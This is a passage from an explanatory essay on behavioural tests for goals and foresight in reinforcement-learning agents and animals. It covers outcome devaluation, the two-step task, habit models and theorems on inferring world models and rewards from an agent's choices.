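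Liu and colleagues saw no success from random actions in 600,000 episodes of each robot-arm task or 400,000 episodes of the maze. The single-goal agent first succeeded after an average of 3,197 trials with the lid, 9,329 with the block, 15,895 with the peg and 11,724 in the maze. Before succeeding at the robot-arm tasks, it learned to move the arm, then push the object, then pick it up. It also did things with no obvious connection to the goal, such as flipping the lid over.

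The agent learned by contrastive reinforcement learning, which trains two encoders. One turns a state and an action into a list of numbers, φ(s, a), and the other turns a later state into a list of the same length, ψ(s′). Training makes the dot product of the two lists large when s′ followed the action and small when s′ came from elsewhere in the data. The policy learns to choose actions that make the dot product of φ(s, a) and ψ(g) large, where g is the goal. After enough training, this dot product measures how much more likely g is after the action than in general.

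The method beat a version trained on goals of graded difficulty chosen by people. Liu and colleagues had expected the method to explore badly, because the encoders have no examples of a goal that the agent has never reached, so their estimates for that goal should be meaningless. Exploration became ineffective when they replaced the two encoders with a single network that took the state, action and goal together. They concluded that the learned representations mattered, but could not explain how.

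### What guides the single-goal agent

Much of the explanation comes from Bastankhah and colleagues, who assume that training makes φ(s, a) equal to the average of ψ over the states that follow the action. The product φ(s, a) · ψ(g) is then the average similarity between those future states and the goal, as the encoder represents them. An agent that maximises this product goes where it expects to find states that resemble the goal.

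At the start of training, nearly all states have similar lists, so almost every state resembles the goal. States that the agent visits without finding the goal then become less similar to it. Training has to make the lists of visited states distinguishable, and a component that they all share does not help. It also limits how different the lists can be, because each has a fixed length of 1. If two states both have a similarity of 0.9 to the goal, their similarity to each other cannot be lower than 2 × 0.9² − 1 = 0.62, whereas without a shared component it could be as low as −1. Bastankhah and colleagues prove that, under simplified conditions, training removes the shared component completely, so explored states end with zero similarity to the goal. Once the agent finds the goal, the states on the successful route become more similar to it.

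This is close to optimism, because the agent treats a place as promising until it has been there. Bastankhah and colleagues found the same two phases in a small version without neural networks, which stored 16 numbers for each state and had access to the true effects of its actions. When they instead stored a single similarity score for each pair of states, the agent needed about 100 times as many samples. The agent therefore didn't need a neural network, but it was important that each state's numbers were shared across comparisons.

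They also gave the small version a random list of numbers as its goal, matching no state in the maze. The agent still explored until it had covered the whole maze, then wandered at random. The original agent, given an impossible goal in a maze, had seemed to head for it and got stuck. In a related experiment, they set two patches of the maze to have no similarity to this imaginary goal at the start. The agent with the fixed goal avoided both patches, but an agent given a new random goal in each episode did not. This is the closest result to the test of changing the goal before the agent succeeds. It shows that attempts can depend on the goal input even when that input describes nothing in the world.

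Interventions on the standard agent also suggest that its representation of the goal guides exploration. When Bastankhah and colleagues moved the agent closer to the goal partway through training, it went to the nearest region whose representation resembled the goal's, even when a shorter path led to the goal itself. They then gave a patch in one room the same representation as the goal. The agent visited that room much more often and detoured to the patch even on runs that reached the real goal. When they gave a whole room the opposite of the goal's representation, the agent avoided it.

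These results are good evidence that ψ(g) is a represented goal. It encodes an observation of the condition to bring about, controls which actions the agent takes, and can lead the agent to the wrong place. It can also be combined with another goal in a simple way. When Bastankhah and colleagues added the lists for two goals in the small version, the agent visited both with nearly equal frequency. The results are much weaker evidence that the agent knows where the goal is or what will lead to it. Before the first success, the agent's expectations come largely from where it has already been, which is why a meaningless goal can also drive exploration.

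The real goal may still make the search more selective than a novelty bonus would. After 300,000 steps in the maze with the random coordinate, the single-goal agent had visited 36 per cent of the possible grid cells, against 91 per cent for the agent with a novelty bonus. Some of that gap could arise because the single-goal agent settles on a route after it succeeds. But in the ordinary maze it had visited 90 per cent of cells and the novelty agent 82 per cent, so the single-goal agent doesn't simply stop exploring sooner.

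Much of what looks like foresight here also came from the design. The designers chose the goal, gave the agent an observation of it, wrote a training rule that relates states by which ones follow others, and trained the policy to seek states that match its input. Liu and colleagues' agent collected data for one goal, but its policy updates trained it to reach many states from its own experience, and it did worse without that training. The designers did not specify the particular skills or the order in which they appeared.

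In *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration* (Park, Son and colleagues, 2026), the agent calculates a series of waypoints between its representations of its present state and the goal, choosing how many to use based on how far apart the two appear to be. It then pursues the furthest waypoint that it estimates it can reach. In simulation, it learned to build towers of up to eight cubes, a task at which strong novelty-seeking methods never succeeded in a billion steps. It made little progress on the eight-cube tower when it used a fixed number of waypoints or none. The full agent also did better than the other methods tested in two mazes where the only training goal was the most distant location.

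The waypoints are internal states that stand for conditions on the way to the goal, and the agent uses them to choose its actions. They are close to a plan, although they form a sequence of situations instead of actions. But Park and colleagues wrote the formula that produces the waypoints, so their results show that this kind of planning helps exploration, not whether reward alone would lead a network to plan.

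## Which behavioural tests separate foresight from habit?

Once an agent has learned a task, an experimenter can change one part of the task and watch what the agent does before it has experienced the new results. If its behaviour changes immediately and in the right direction, it is combining information about the change with something it had already learned. Psychologists developed these tests for animals, and most of them can also be used on programs.

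### Puzzle boxes and mazes

In the 1890s the psychologist Edward Thorndike shut cats in cages he called puzzle boxes, with food visible outside. Each box opened with a different movement, such as pressing a lever or pulling a string. Blaisdell (2017), in *Cognitive Dimension of Operant Learning*, describes how a cat would claw, bite and squeeze at everything until some movement freed it by chance. Over repeated trials the useless movements dropped out and the cat escaped faster. Thorndike concluded that the cat did not understand how its movement related to its escape. In his account, escape strengthens a link between the box and the movement, and the cat learns only that link.

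The shorter escape times are weak evidence for this conclusion, because a cat that had learned what the lever does would also get faster. Edward Tolman, who thought that animals act on expectations, looked for results that Thorndike's account could not explain. In one experiment from his laboratory, rats found bran mash at the end of a maze on each of nine trials. On the tenth they found sunflower seeds, which they like less. On the eleventh they ran more slowly than before, and were also slower than rats that had always received seeds.

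A stored value alone cannot produce that last result, because it moves from the worth of mash towards the worth of seeds and never goes below it. The rats seem to have reacted to disappointment, which requires only a prediction of reward, so the experiment doesn't establish that they expected mash in particular.

In 1930, Tolman and Honzik ran rats through a maze with many dead ends and counted each entry into a dead end as an error. One group found food in the final box on every trial, and their errors fell steadily. A second group never found food. A third group found none for ten trials, then found some on the eleventh. On the twelfth trial, the third group's errors dropped sharply, and these rats did at least as well as the first group.

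The corridor agent could not do this, because its first reward changes only one entry in its table. The rats must have learned something about the layout without food as a reward. Psychologists call this latent learning. The result counts against plain Q-learning, although a Q-learner that replayed its remembered steps after the eleventh run could match the rats.

Blaisdell points out that the reward in such experiments changed in the maze itself, so the new reward might have altered the rats' responses directly, without any expectation. A better test changes the reward's value outside the maze. Tolman and Gleitman came close to this in 1949. Their rats found equal amounts of food in a dark box at one end of a T-shaped maze and in a lit box at the other. After receiving shocks in a separate dark room, the rats avoided the dark box, so they had evidently learned which turn led to it.

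### Making the reward worthless

An outcome devaluation test makes a reward less valuable to an animal outside the task, then checks whether the animal immediately performs the action that earned it less often. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and also gave them a second food that did not depend on pressing. They then made one group averse to the food it had earned and a control group averse to the other food. Experimenters create such an aversion by letting the rat eat the food and then injecting it with lithium chloride, which makes it ill, as Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) explain in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*.

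When the rats returned to the lever, it no longer delivered food, a procedure psychologists call testing in extinction. The rats averse to the earned food pressed less than the control rats. They could not have learned to press less during the test, because pressing never produced the food they now disliked. The control rats had an aversion too, so a general effect of acquiring one could not explain the difference. A later test, in which the rats could earn food again, confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

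Colwill and Rescorla made the test more specific in 1985. Each rat learned to press a lever and pull a chain, one for food pellets and the other for a sugar solution. After the researchers paired one reward with illness, the rats did less of the action that had earned it and kept up the other. A rat that had stored only the value of each action would have had no reason to treat the two actions differently.

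Anthony Dickinson later turned the logic of these tests into a two-part criterion. *Goal-Directed and Habitual Processes*, a set of lecture notes, quotes it from a 2016 paper. An action is goal-directed if it depends on representations of what it causes and of what that result is worth now, and if the two interact so that the action makes sense as a way to get the result. The first part is an expectation of the outcome, and the second adds a reason to bring it about, so an agent that meets both has much of what a represented goal requires. Dickinson contrasts such actions with habits, which a situation triggers because the action was rewarded there before.

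The same rat can show foresight or habit, depending on its training. *Actions, Policies, Values, and the Basal Ganglia* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) summarises experiments in which moderately trained rats respond to devaluation and extensively trained rats often don't. Rats that have learned several actions for several outcomes tend to stay sensitive to devaluation even after long training. Daw and colleagues propose that the brain has two controllers, one that searches a model and one that uses stored values, and follows whichever has the more certain estimates at the time.

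### Two levers

The test is easy to apply to algorithms. Suppose the left lever gives pellets, worth 1, and the right lever gives sugar, worth 0.8. After training, the experimenter makes pellets worthless while the agent has no access to the levers, then tests the agent without showing it what either lever now yields.

A Q-learner stores a value of 1 for pressing left, which earns pellets, and 0.8 for pressing right, which earns sugar. Nothing in its table links the 1 to pellets, so devaluing them leaves the value unchanged and the agent still presses left. The test has to withhold results because a single press with feedback would correct the agent. With a learning rate of 0.5, the value for left would fall to 1 + 0.5 × (0 − 1) = 0.5, below the 0.8 for right.

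A model-based agent stores which food each action leads to (pellets for left, sugar for right) separately from the value of each food. After the pellets are devalued, it calculates a value of 0 for left and 0.8 for right, so it presses right.

A third kind of agent stores a successor representation, a table of the expected number of visits to each future state after each action. Its entry for left is one visit to pellets and none to sugar, and its entry for right is the reverse. To value an action, it multiplies the expected visits to each state by that state's current value and adds the results. Left now comes to 1 × 0 + 0 × 0.8 = 0 and right comes to 0 × 0 + 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, so this agent also presses right. It uses an expectation about outcomes to choose, but it doesn't work out the steps from the lever to the food, because it has stored only the result of that calculation.

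Changing the routes to the foods separates foresight from habit. Suppose each lever opens a door to a room, and one passage leads from the left room to the pellets and another from the right room to the sugar. The value of each food stays the same, and we can ignore discounting. The experimenter swaps the passages, then lets the agent explore from inside each room, with no access to the levers.

The model-based agent learns that the left room now leads to sugar and the right room to pellets. Its model already records which lever opens which room, so it computes a value of 0.8 for left and 1 for right, and presses right. The successor agent corrects its entries for the two rooms, but its entry for the left lever still predicts pellets, so it computes 1 for left and 0.8 for right, and presses left. The Q-learner also presses left, because exploring the rooms changes only the values of the rooms.

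| Agent | Pellets made worthless | Passages swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Best choice | Right | Right |
| Q-learner | Left | Left |
| Successor representation | Right | Left |
| Model-based agent | Right | Right |

The mistake can also last. If the successor agent or the Q-learner keeps pressing left and getting sugar, its value for left sinks towards 0.8 but never below it. The agent must press right at random to discover that right is now better.

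Running these tests on artificial agents poses a practical difficulty. Daw and colleagues note that reinforcement learning usually merges an outcome's identity and its worth into a single function from states to rewards. An agent built this way may be able to learn that pellets are worthless only by collecting them again, so the experimenter has to give it another way to learn this.

### Breaking the link between action and outcome

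Contingency degradation tests the first part of Dickinson's criterion. The experimenter keeps the outcome valuable but makes the action unnecessary for getting it. In a second experiment, Colwill and Rescorla trained rats to press a lever and pull a chain for different foods, then also began delivering one of the foods for free. The rats did less of the action that earned that food but performed the other as often as before.

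An agent that learns values could also produce this result without representing what each action causes. Suppose pellets now arrive with probability 0.1 each second whether the agent presses left, presses right or waits, and that pressing right adds a 0.1 chance of sugar. Counting only the reward in that second, pressing left and waiting are each worth 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and pressing right is worth 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.18. A Q-learner that keeps learning will learn that pressing left is no better than waiting. If pressing takes any effort, it will stop pressing left but keep pressing right. Because rewards continue during contingency degradation, this test separates foresight from value learning less well than devaluation does.

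Rats failed this kind of test in a 1979 experiment by Holland. A tone signalled food, but the food didn't come if the rat approached the food tray during the tone. The rats learned to approach the tray anyway. Doing so kept the food from coming, though an observer would have said that they were going to get it.

The two tests can also give different results. In *The status of human goal-directed actions after manipulations of the action-outcome contingency*, people learned actions for distinct outcomes, and the experimenters then either stopped the outcomes or delivered them regardless of what the participants did. Devaluing an outcome afterwards still reduced the action that had produced it, and neither treatment significantly weakened this effect. People can therefore keep expecting an action to produce an outcome after it no longer does.

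### Pausing at a choice point

A rat at a fork in a maze sometimes stops and looks down one arm and then the other before moving on. Psychologists named this vicarious trial and error in the 1930s, because the rat seemed to be trying out its options without taking them. According to *The hippocampus and exploration*, Tolman described three phases. At first the rat chooses at random and doesn't pause. Then it pauses often while its performance improves, and it stops pausing once it has mastered the task.

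These phases fit an agent that looks ahead, since it has no knowledge to look ahead with at first and has a stored answer later. *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?* reports that animals pause when the options are close in value or when the rules for reward change, and stop pausing when a simple rule such as "turn left at this cue" is enough. *The ventral midline thalamus coordinates prefrontal–hippocampal neural synchrony* describes a study by Steiner and Redish in which the pauses appeared when the experimenters moved the reward to the other arm.

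The hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, contains place cells, each of which fires when the animal is in a particular place. *Active Inference, epistemic value, and vicarious trial and error* (Pezzulo, Cartoni and colleagues, 2016) describes "forward sweeps", in which place cells for the maze arms ahead fire while the rat is still at the fork. The sweeps appear early in learning and disappear soon afterwards. They are better evidence of foresight than the head movements because the activity corresponds to places other than the rat's current location.

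Bett, Allison and colleagues (2012), in *The neural substrates of deliberative decision making*, found that rats with damage to the hippocampus chose less accurately in a task where the reward's location kept reversing. Normal rats paused more before finding the reward than afterwards. *A Machine Learning Approach for Detecting Vicarious Trial and Error Behaviors* adds that the damaged rats paused less than normal ones before finding it. It cites a review by the neuroscientist David Redish for the theory that rats mentally assess their options during the pauses, but cautions that pausing may be related to deliberation without being identical to it.

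A program can also take longer over close choices without predicting any outcome, if it samples noisy estimates of two stored values until one is clearly ahead. Even a sweep of neural activity down an arm of the maze shows only that the rat's brain is representing places ahead. The sweep is part of a plan only if the rat also uses it to compare what it would find in those places.

### How a habit can pass

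Devaluation works as a test because the agent has never met the change before. Suppose designers instead train a Q-learner over thousands of rounds in which one food or the other sometimes becomes worthless, and give it an input that shows which food last made it ill. Its table has separate rows for "pellets bad" and "sugar bad". In the "pellets bad" row, training brings the value of pressing left to 0 and the value of pressing right to 0.8. The agent passes the devaluation test on its first press, although no entry links the left lever to pellets. It has learned to press right when the input shows that pellets made it ill, just as it could have learned to press right when a coloured light came on.

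The same problem affects a popular laboratory substitute for devaluation, the two-step task, which Nathaniel Daw and others introduced in 2011. Kool, Cushman and Gershman describe how it works in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*. A participant first chooses A or B. In 70 per cent of trials, A leads to place *a* and B leads to place *b*. In the other 30 per cent, each leads to the other place. Each place offers a chance of reward that drifts slowly over the session.

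Trials in which a rare transition ends in reward help distinguish the two kinds of learner. Suppose both places have an estimated value of 0.5, and the participant chooses A, lands unexpectedly in *b* and wins 1. With a learning rate of 0.5, a model-free learner that credits the reward directly to its first choice raises the value of A from 0.5 to 0.75 and chooses A again. A model-based learner raises the value of *b* to 0.75. It then calculates 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575 for A and 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.675 for B, so it switches to B. Human participants show a mixture of the two patterns.

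Some evidence suggests that the task measures what devaluation tests measure. In *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015) had 90 people play two such games, one for gold coins and one for silver. After 200 trials, the researchers announced that the container for one kind of coin was full, so further coins of that kind would earn nothing. Each choice cost one cent, and the results were now hidden. People who had shown more of the model-based pattern earlier were better at withholding choices in the worthless game, but the strength of the model-free pattern did not predict this.

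Yet an agent can show the model-based pattern without predicting where its choice will lead. In *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) simulated a simpler version of the task, in which common transitions occurred on 80 per cent of trials and the reward probabilities in the two places, 0.8 and 0.2, swapped every 50 trials. They changed the original task because planning hardly increases reward in it. Their planner was rewarded on 55.7 per cent of trials in the original and their simple model-free agent on 55.8 per cent. In the new version, the figures were 64.9 and 59.4 per cent.

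In the new version, even the simple model-free agent appeared to respond to the type of transition, although it was designed to ignore it. This happened because, when the agent's stored values strongly favour one action, that action is usually correct, and the correct action makes rewards after common transitions more likely. Trials with such rewards therefore tend to come before a repeated choice, whatever the agent learns from them. Akam and colleagues could remove this effect by allowing for the agent's tendency to repeat correct choices.

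That correction did not rule out two other agents. One used the last trial as a cue, learning to choose A after a reward in *a* or no reward in *b*, and B in the other two cases. Model-free learning can acquire these four rules, which then need no more updating. The other agent kept a running estimate of which place was currently good. If the odds start even, one reward in *a* raises the probability that *a* is good to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8. The agent then applied a fixed rule, choosing A if *a* was probably good and B otherwise.

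The agent with the four rules could be distinguished from the planner because only the most recent trial affected its choices. The agent with the running estimate behaved much like the planner and won about as often. Akam and colleagues could tell these two apart by fitting models to their choices, but they had simulated sessions of 10,000 trials, and people in the original task do about 200. The researchers think it unlikely that most human results come from such strategies, since participants are told how the task works and practise it only briefly. That reasoning does not cover animals that train for months or people who have had a lot of extra practice. After such practice, people's apparently model-based choices no longer suffer when they do a second task at the same time.

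In *Prefrontal Cortex as a Meta-Reinforcement Learning System* (2018), Wang and colleagues used a model-free algorithm to train a recurrent network, which carries activity over from one step to the next, on many rounds of the two-step task. With its weights fixed, the network still adapted its choices from trial to trial in the model-based pattern, so anything it learned during the test must have been in its activity. The pattern of choices alone does not show whether that activity included predictions of where each action would lead or only an estimate of which place was good.

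Akam and colleagues suggest occasionally reversing the transitions, so that A starts leading mostly to *b*. The fixed rule "if *a* is good, choose A" then gives the wrong answer, while a planner only has to learn the new transitions. The experiments in *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* used reversals for this reason. Reversals make planning harder to imitate, but an agent could still do it by learning a separate set of rules for each arrangement. This would be easiest when a signal marks the reversal, as in *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*.

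### How an agent with foresight can fail

An agent that keeps pressing for worthless pellets seems to rely on stored values, and many researchers have identified habits with model-free learning. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019) point out in *Habits without Values* that psychologists traditionally understood a habit as an action that a situation triggers directly, with no evaluation of results. In their model, an action becomes habitual because the agent has taken it recently, and the habit does not encode outcomes.

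Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent in the two-lever example plans correctly but also has a habit strength for each lever, starting at 0. Each press of the left lever moves its habit strength a tenth of the remaining distance to 1. The agent adds habit strength to planned value and presses the lever with the higher total. During training it prefers pellets, so it presses left every time. The left lever's habit strength is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65 after ten presses and 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88 after twenty. The right lever's stays at 0.

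Now pellets become worthless, so the planned values are 0 for left and 0.8 for right. An agent that trained for ten presses compares 0.65 for left with 0.8 for right and presses right, while one that trained for twenty compares 0.88 with 0.8 and presses left. The second agent fails the test like an extensively trained rat, although it correctly predicts each lever's outcome, assigns that outcome its current value and has no cached value. Gillan and colleagues make the related point that failing a devaluation test cannot show whether habit has grown stronger or goal-directed control has grown weaker.

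Experimenters have to vary repetition and reward separately to distinguish their effects. In *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) varied how often people made a response independently of its value. More frequent responses became stronger habits, and the strength of these frequency-based habits was only weakly related to value-based measures of habit.

An agent may also fail a devaluation test because it hasn't fully learned that the reward has lost its value. Balleine and colleagues trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for sugar solution. Eight received lithium chloride straight after drinking the solution, and eight received it six hours later, too late to connect it with the sugar. In a test without sugar the next day, the first eight performed the second action less than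 the others did. The groups did not differ on the first action, so someone who had recorded only that action would have called it a habit.

A second experiment suggests that the first action did depend on what the sugar was worth, but that the rats had to taste it to find out that they now disliked it. All the rats became ill straight after the sugar. Before the test, half of them tasted it again and the others received only water. The rats that had tasted the sugar again performed the first action less. Balleine and colleagues think that the second action, which comes just before the sugar, responds to a more automatic process that doesn't need this tasting.

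The same behaviour can also look habitual or goal-directed depending on how thoroughly the experimenter devalues the reward. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* (Eder and Dignath, 2019) reviews experiments in which a cue for a particular reward prompts people or animals to make the response that earns it. Weak devaluation, such as letting subjects eat their fill of the food, left the prompted response intact, but strong and complete devaluation disrupted it considerably.

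### Changing what training held constant

A test of foresight has to change a relation that stayed fixed throughout training, because an agent can learn a direct response to anything that varied. A change in the value of food pellets was new to rats that had only ever found them good to eat. An agent trained on thousands of such changes could have learned a direct response to them, so the experimenter has to change something else, such as which lever gives which food.

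The agent must also be able to learn about the change without performing the action, and the experimenter should check that it has done so. Gillan and colleagues gave their participants four seconds to grab coins from a display of gold and silver ones, to see whether they still wanted the worthless kind. The test should hide the results of the agent's actions or count only its first choice. It should also offer a second action whose outcome has kept its value, so that a general loss of interest isn't mistaken for foresight.

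When training has varied nearly everything, the experimenter can combine changes that the agent has met only separately. For example, the two-lever agent's training might have included some rounds in which pellets were worthless and others in which the levers had swapped foods, but none with both changes. Either change alone makes the right lever better. With both, the left lever is better because it gives sugar, worth 0.8, while the right lever gives worthless pellets.

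A policy that had learned a separate adjustment for each change and added them up would choose the wrong lever when both changes were made together. In ordinary rounds, the left lever is worth 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 more than the right. Making pellets worthless moves this difference to −0.8, a shift of −1. Swapping the foods instead moves it to −0.2, a shift of −0.4. Adding both shifts gives 0.2 − 1 − 0.4 = −1.2, a strong preference for right. An agent that predicts which food each lever will give and looks up that food's value gets a difference of 0.8 − 0 = 0.8 and presses left.

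A wrong answer here is harder to interpret than a right one, because a network may represent outcomes well in familiar situations and still fail when two unusual inputs arrive together. It helps to test each change alone just before the combination, and to include a second combination for which adding the adjustments for each change gives the right answer. An agent that fails on both combinations may be unable to handle two unusual inputs at once, whereas one that fails only where the sum is wrong is probably relying on the adjustments.

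## How much can behaviour alone prove about what is inside?

A devaluation test checks one expectation at a time. An analyst can learn far more from an agent that can pursue many different goals, because its choices depend on how its environment works. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that if such an agent succeeds nearly as often as possible, an analyst can use its choices alone to work out the probabilities that govern its environment.

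### Turning choices into probabilities

The theorem applies to a deterministic, goal-conditioned policy that observes the full state. The environment must have finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, and the agent must be able to get from any state to any other. A simple goal is a condition to satisfy now, at the next step or eventually, and simple goals can be combined into sequences or alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot could meet its goal either by completing a repair step by step or by finding an engineer and reporting the fault.

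The strength of the result depends on two numbers. The depth n is the number of conditions in the longest sequence that a goal contains. The failure rate δ compares the agent with the best possible policy, so an agent with δ = 0.5 succeeds at least half as often as that policy on every goal up to depth n. Let P be the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. Richens and colleagues show that the policy determines an estimate of P whose error is at most

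√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For P = 0.5 and n = 101, the error is at most √(0.5 / 100) = 0.071 if the agent is optimal, and √(0.5 / 50) = 0.1 if δ = 0.5. Competence at deeper goals can therefore make up for frequent failure. The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. For P = 0.01 and an optimal agent, the limit on the error is 0.014, which is more than P, so the agent could treat the event as impossible.

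The proof uses either-or goals to turn the agent's choices into measurements. Suppose cell 3 of the corridor is slippery, so that a step right from there reaches cell 4 with probability 0.75 and otherwise leaves the agent in cell 3, and suppose entering cell 5 no longer ends the run. An analyst who doesn't know this probability puts the agent in cell 1 and gives it a goal about its first four attempts to step right from cell 3. The agent must either start by stepping right and then reach cell 4 on at most k of those attempts, or start by stepping left and then reach cell 4 on more than k of them. It can't influence the slips, and every attempt counts, so its best choice is the likelier option, and its first step shows which option it picked.

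For k = 2, the chance of getting through at most twice is 0.262 and the chance of getting through more than twice is 0.738, so an optimal agent steps left. For k = 3, the chances are 0.684 and 0.316, so it steps right. The switch at k = 3 gives an estimate of 3/4 = 0.75. This estimate is exact partly by luck, because the theorem guarantees only an error below 0.22 with four attempts. Each attempt adds two conditions to the goal and the first step adds one, so four attempts give a depth of 9 and 50 attempts give a depth of 101.

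A less competent agent may switch at a different k. With δ = 0.5 the agent would have to make the same choices here, because the worse option is always less than half as likely as the better one. With δ = 0.6 it could still step left at k = 3, since 0.316 is more than 0.4 × 0.684 = 0.274. The analyst would then find the switch at k = 4 and wrongly conclude that the step never fails.

Richens and colleagues tried a simpler version of the procedure on agents in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, yet the procedure still worked fairly well. For goals up to depth 50, the mean error fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for agents trained on 10,000. But each agent built a model from its experience and planned with it, so the experiment tested whether the procedure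 could recover a model that was already there. For agents without a built-in model, the evidence that a model can be recovered comes from the proof.

The proof needs goals with several steps. In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues show that if an agent's goals concern only the next state, no procedure can narrow down the probabilities from its policy. Suppose two levers each deliver a pellet with the same probability. Either choice is optimal, whether that probability is 0.01 or 0.99, so the agent can choose perfectly without knowing it.

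### Simpler goals and single transitions

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the first theorem to agents that randomise and agents that see only part of their environment. The extended theorem requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent could achieve at least half the best possible success rate by tossing a fair coin between the two options of every either-or goal, and its choices would reveal nothing.

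Cifuentes also found that much simpler goals are enough if the agent doesn't randomise. The goal "at most k times" covers every order in which the successes and failures could fall, but an analyst can use goals with only two alternatives. In the slippery corridor, the agent could choose between succeeding several times in a row and failing on the first attempt. Four successes in a row have probability 0.75⁴ = 0.316, so an optimal agent would choose them over a failure, which has probability 0.25. Five in a row have probability 0.237, so it would choose the failure instead. From these two choices, the analyst can infer that P⁴ is at least 1 − P and P⁵ is at most 1 − P, which is true only if P is between about 0.724 and 0.755. In general, the error shrinks in proportion to (log n) / n, faster than the 1/√n of the original bound.

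Real agents tend to be competent at some things and poor at others. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove that a policy which falls short of optimal, and which considers only the current state and the goal, will exceed any failure rate below 1 on some sufficiently deep goal. They therefore assess one transition at a time, using goals whose best possible success rate depends on that transition alone. If δ is below 0.5, the error of their estimate is at most

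1 / [ 2(m + 1)(1 − 2δ) ] + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

where m is the number of attempts. With P = 0.5 and 50 attempts, this comes to 0.0098 for an optimal agent, compared with 0.071 from the earlier bound. With δ = 0.3 it comes to 0.212, whereas the earlier bound gives 0.085. The refinement therefore helps when the agent rarely fails, and Richens and colleagues had already shown that their own error shrinks faster in that case.

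A more serious limitation is that the method certifies a transition only after checking the agent's choices against the true probability, or a good estimate of it. The analyst therefore learns where the agent's choices agree with what the analyst already knows. The certification can still be useful. In a 625-cell maze, Lu and colleagues' agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when both lay on certified transitions, but it often got stuck in loops when the objects it needed lay on uncertified ones.

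When an agent does badly, its behaviour is much harder to interpret, because the agent might have a wrong model of its environment or might be planning badly with a correct one. Lu and colleagues prove that, for such an agent, one can construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour counts as competent. For example, an agent that is supposed to reach cell 5 but keeps walking left would be doing well if "left" and "right" were swapped.

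### Information the agent may not use

In all these results, the analyst chooses the goals and supplies them as input, so the theorems can't be used to discover an objective the analyst didn't already know. The theorems also don't apply to the original corridor agent, which has one fixed training objective and receives no description of it. That agent succeeds perfectly, although its table is the same for two different corridors.

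The theorems also do not show whether an agent uses the information in its policy. Richens and colleagues state that they prove a world model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it for planning or anything else. Similarly, someone could work out from the times of high water in a tide table how long the moon takes to return to the same place in the sky, but the table has no entry for the moon, and a sailor can use it without knowing any astronomy.

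Cifuentes's results for partly hidden environments show how little an agent may do with the information. If all the cells of the slippery corridor look alike, the agent can still be optimal on the either-or goals by taking the right first step and then wandering at random, because wandering eventually produces the four attempts and nothing penalises delay. It may achieve the goal without detecting that it has done so. Only its first steps contain information about the probability of 0.75. Cifuentes notes that if the goals concerned what the agent observes instead of the true states, an optimal agent would not need to know the underlying world.

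The estimates also describe the real environment, which may differ from what the agent's own model predicts. Richens and colleagues show that the procedure would return the agent's model if the agent were nearly optimal according to that model. An observer could then infer the agent's expectations from its behaviour, but only by first assuming that the agent has a model and acts on it consistently.

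### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

Richens and colleagues compare their result with two older problems. Planning finds a policy from a goal and a world model. Inverse reinforcement learning finds a goal, in the form of a reward function, from a policy and a world model. Their procedure finds a world model from a policy and a goal. Each method needs two of the three to find the third, but someone watching an unfamiliar agent may have only its policy.

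Inverse reinforcement learning usually can't single out one reward function, even when the observer knows the environment exactly. In the original corridor, the agent walks right from every cell. This policy is best whether entering cell 5 gives a reward of 1 or 7. It is also best if cell 5 gives no reward and every step carries a penalty of 1, because reaching cell 5 ends the run. If every reward is zero, all policies are equally good, so a reward of zero fits this behaviour and any other, in any environment.

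An experimenter can narrow the set of possible objectives by testing the agent in new environments. For example, if the experimenter adds an exit next to cell 1 that ends the run without a reward, an agent that maximises a reward at cell 5 still walks right, while one that minimises its total step penalty takes the new exit. Richens and colleagues, citing Amin and Singh's 2016 paper *Towards resolving unidentifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, say that an observer needs the optimal policy in several environments to determine the reward fully. Even then, the observer needs further assumptions to rule out a reward of zero everywhere and to fix the scale of the rewards.

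The reward that such experiments recover may be only the training objective, not a goal the agent represents. If the corridor agent learns afresh in each new corridor, its behaviour will point to a reward at cell 5 because the designer put one there. Measures of goal-directedness that rate how well some reward explains an agent's behaviour have the same ambiguity.

If the observer knows neither the agent's goal nor its model, a wrong guess about one can hide a wrong guess about the other. An agent that walks right to cell 5 might have cell 5 as its goal, or it might have cell 1 as its goal and a model that reverses left and right. The observer could tell the two apart by checking whether the agent changes course when it sees where its steps lead, but an agent that never updates its model would keep walking right in both cases.

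### Two models that agree until something changes

Even knowing an agent's goal and all of its past behaviour may not be enough to predict its next choice. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) makes three assumptions that help the observer. The agent acts on a causal model, which specifies how each variable depends on others and therefore what would happen if someone changed one of them. It always makes the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model. Its model correctly predicts the results of every decision in its training environment.

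Their example is a medical system that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the simplest reading of their equations, there are five equally common kinds of patient, who differ in ways that nobody records. In training, kinds 1 and 4 have healthy blood pressure and the others don't. The system must then treat patients who also take a second drug, which gives everyone healthy blood pressure. The table lists the treatments that lead each kind of patient to recover under two possible models.

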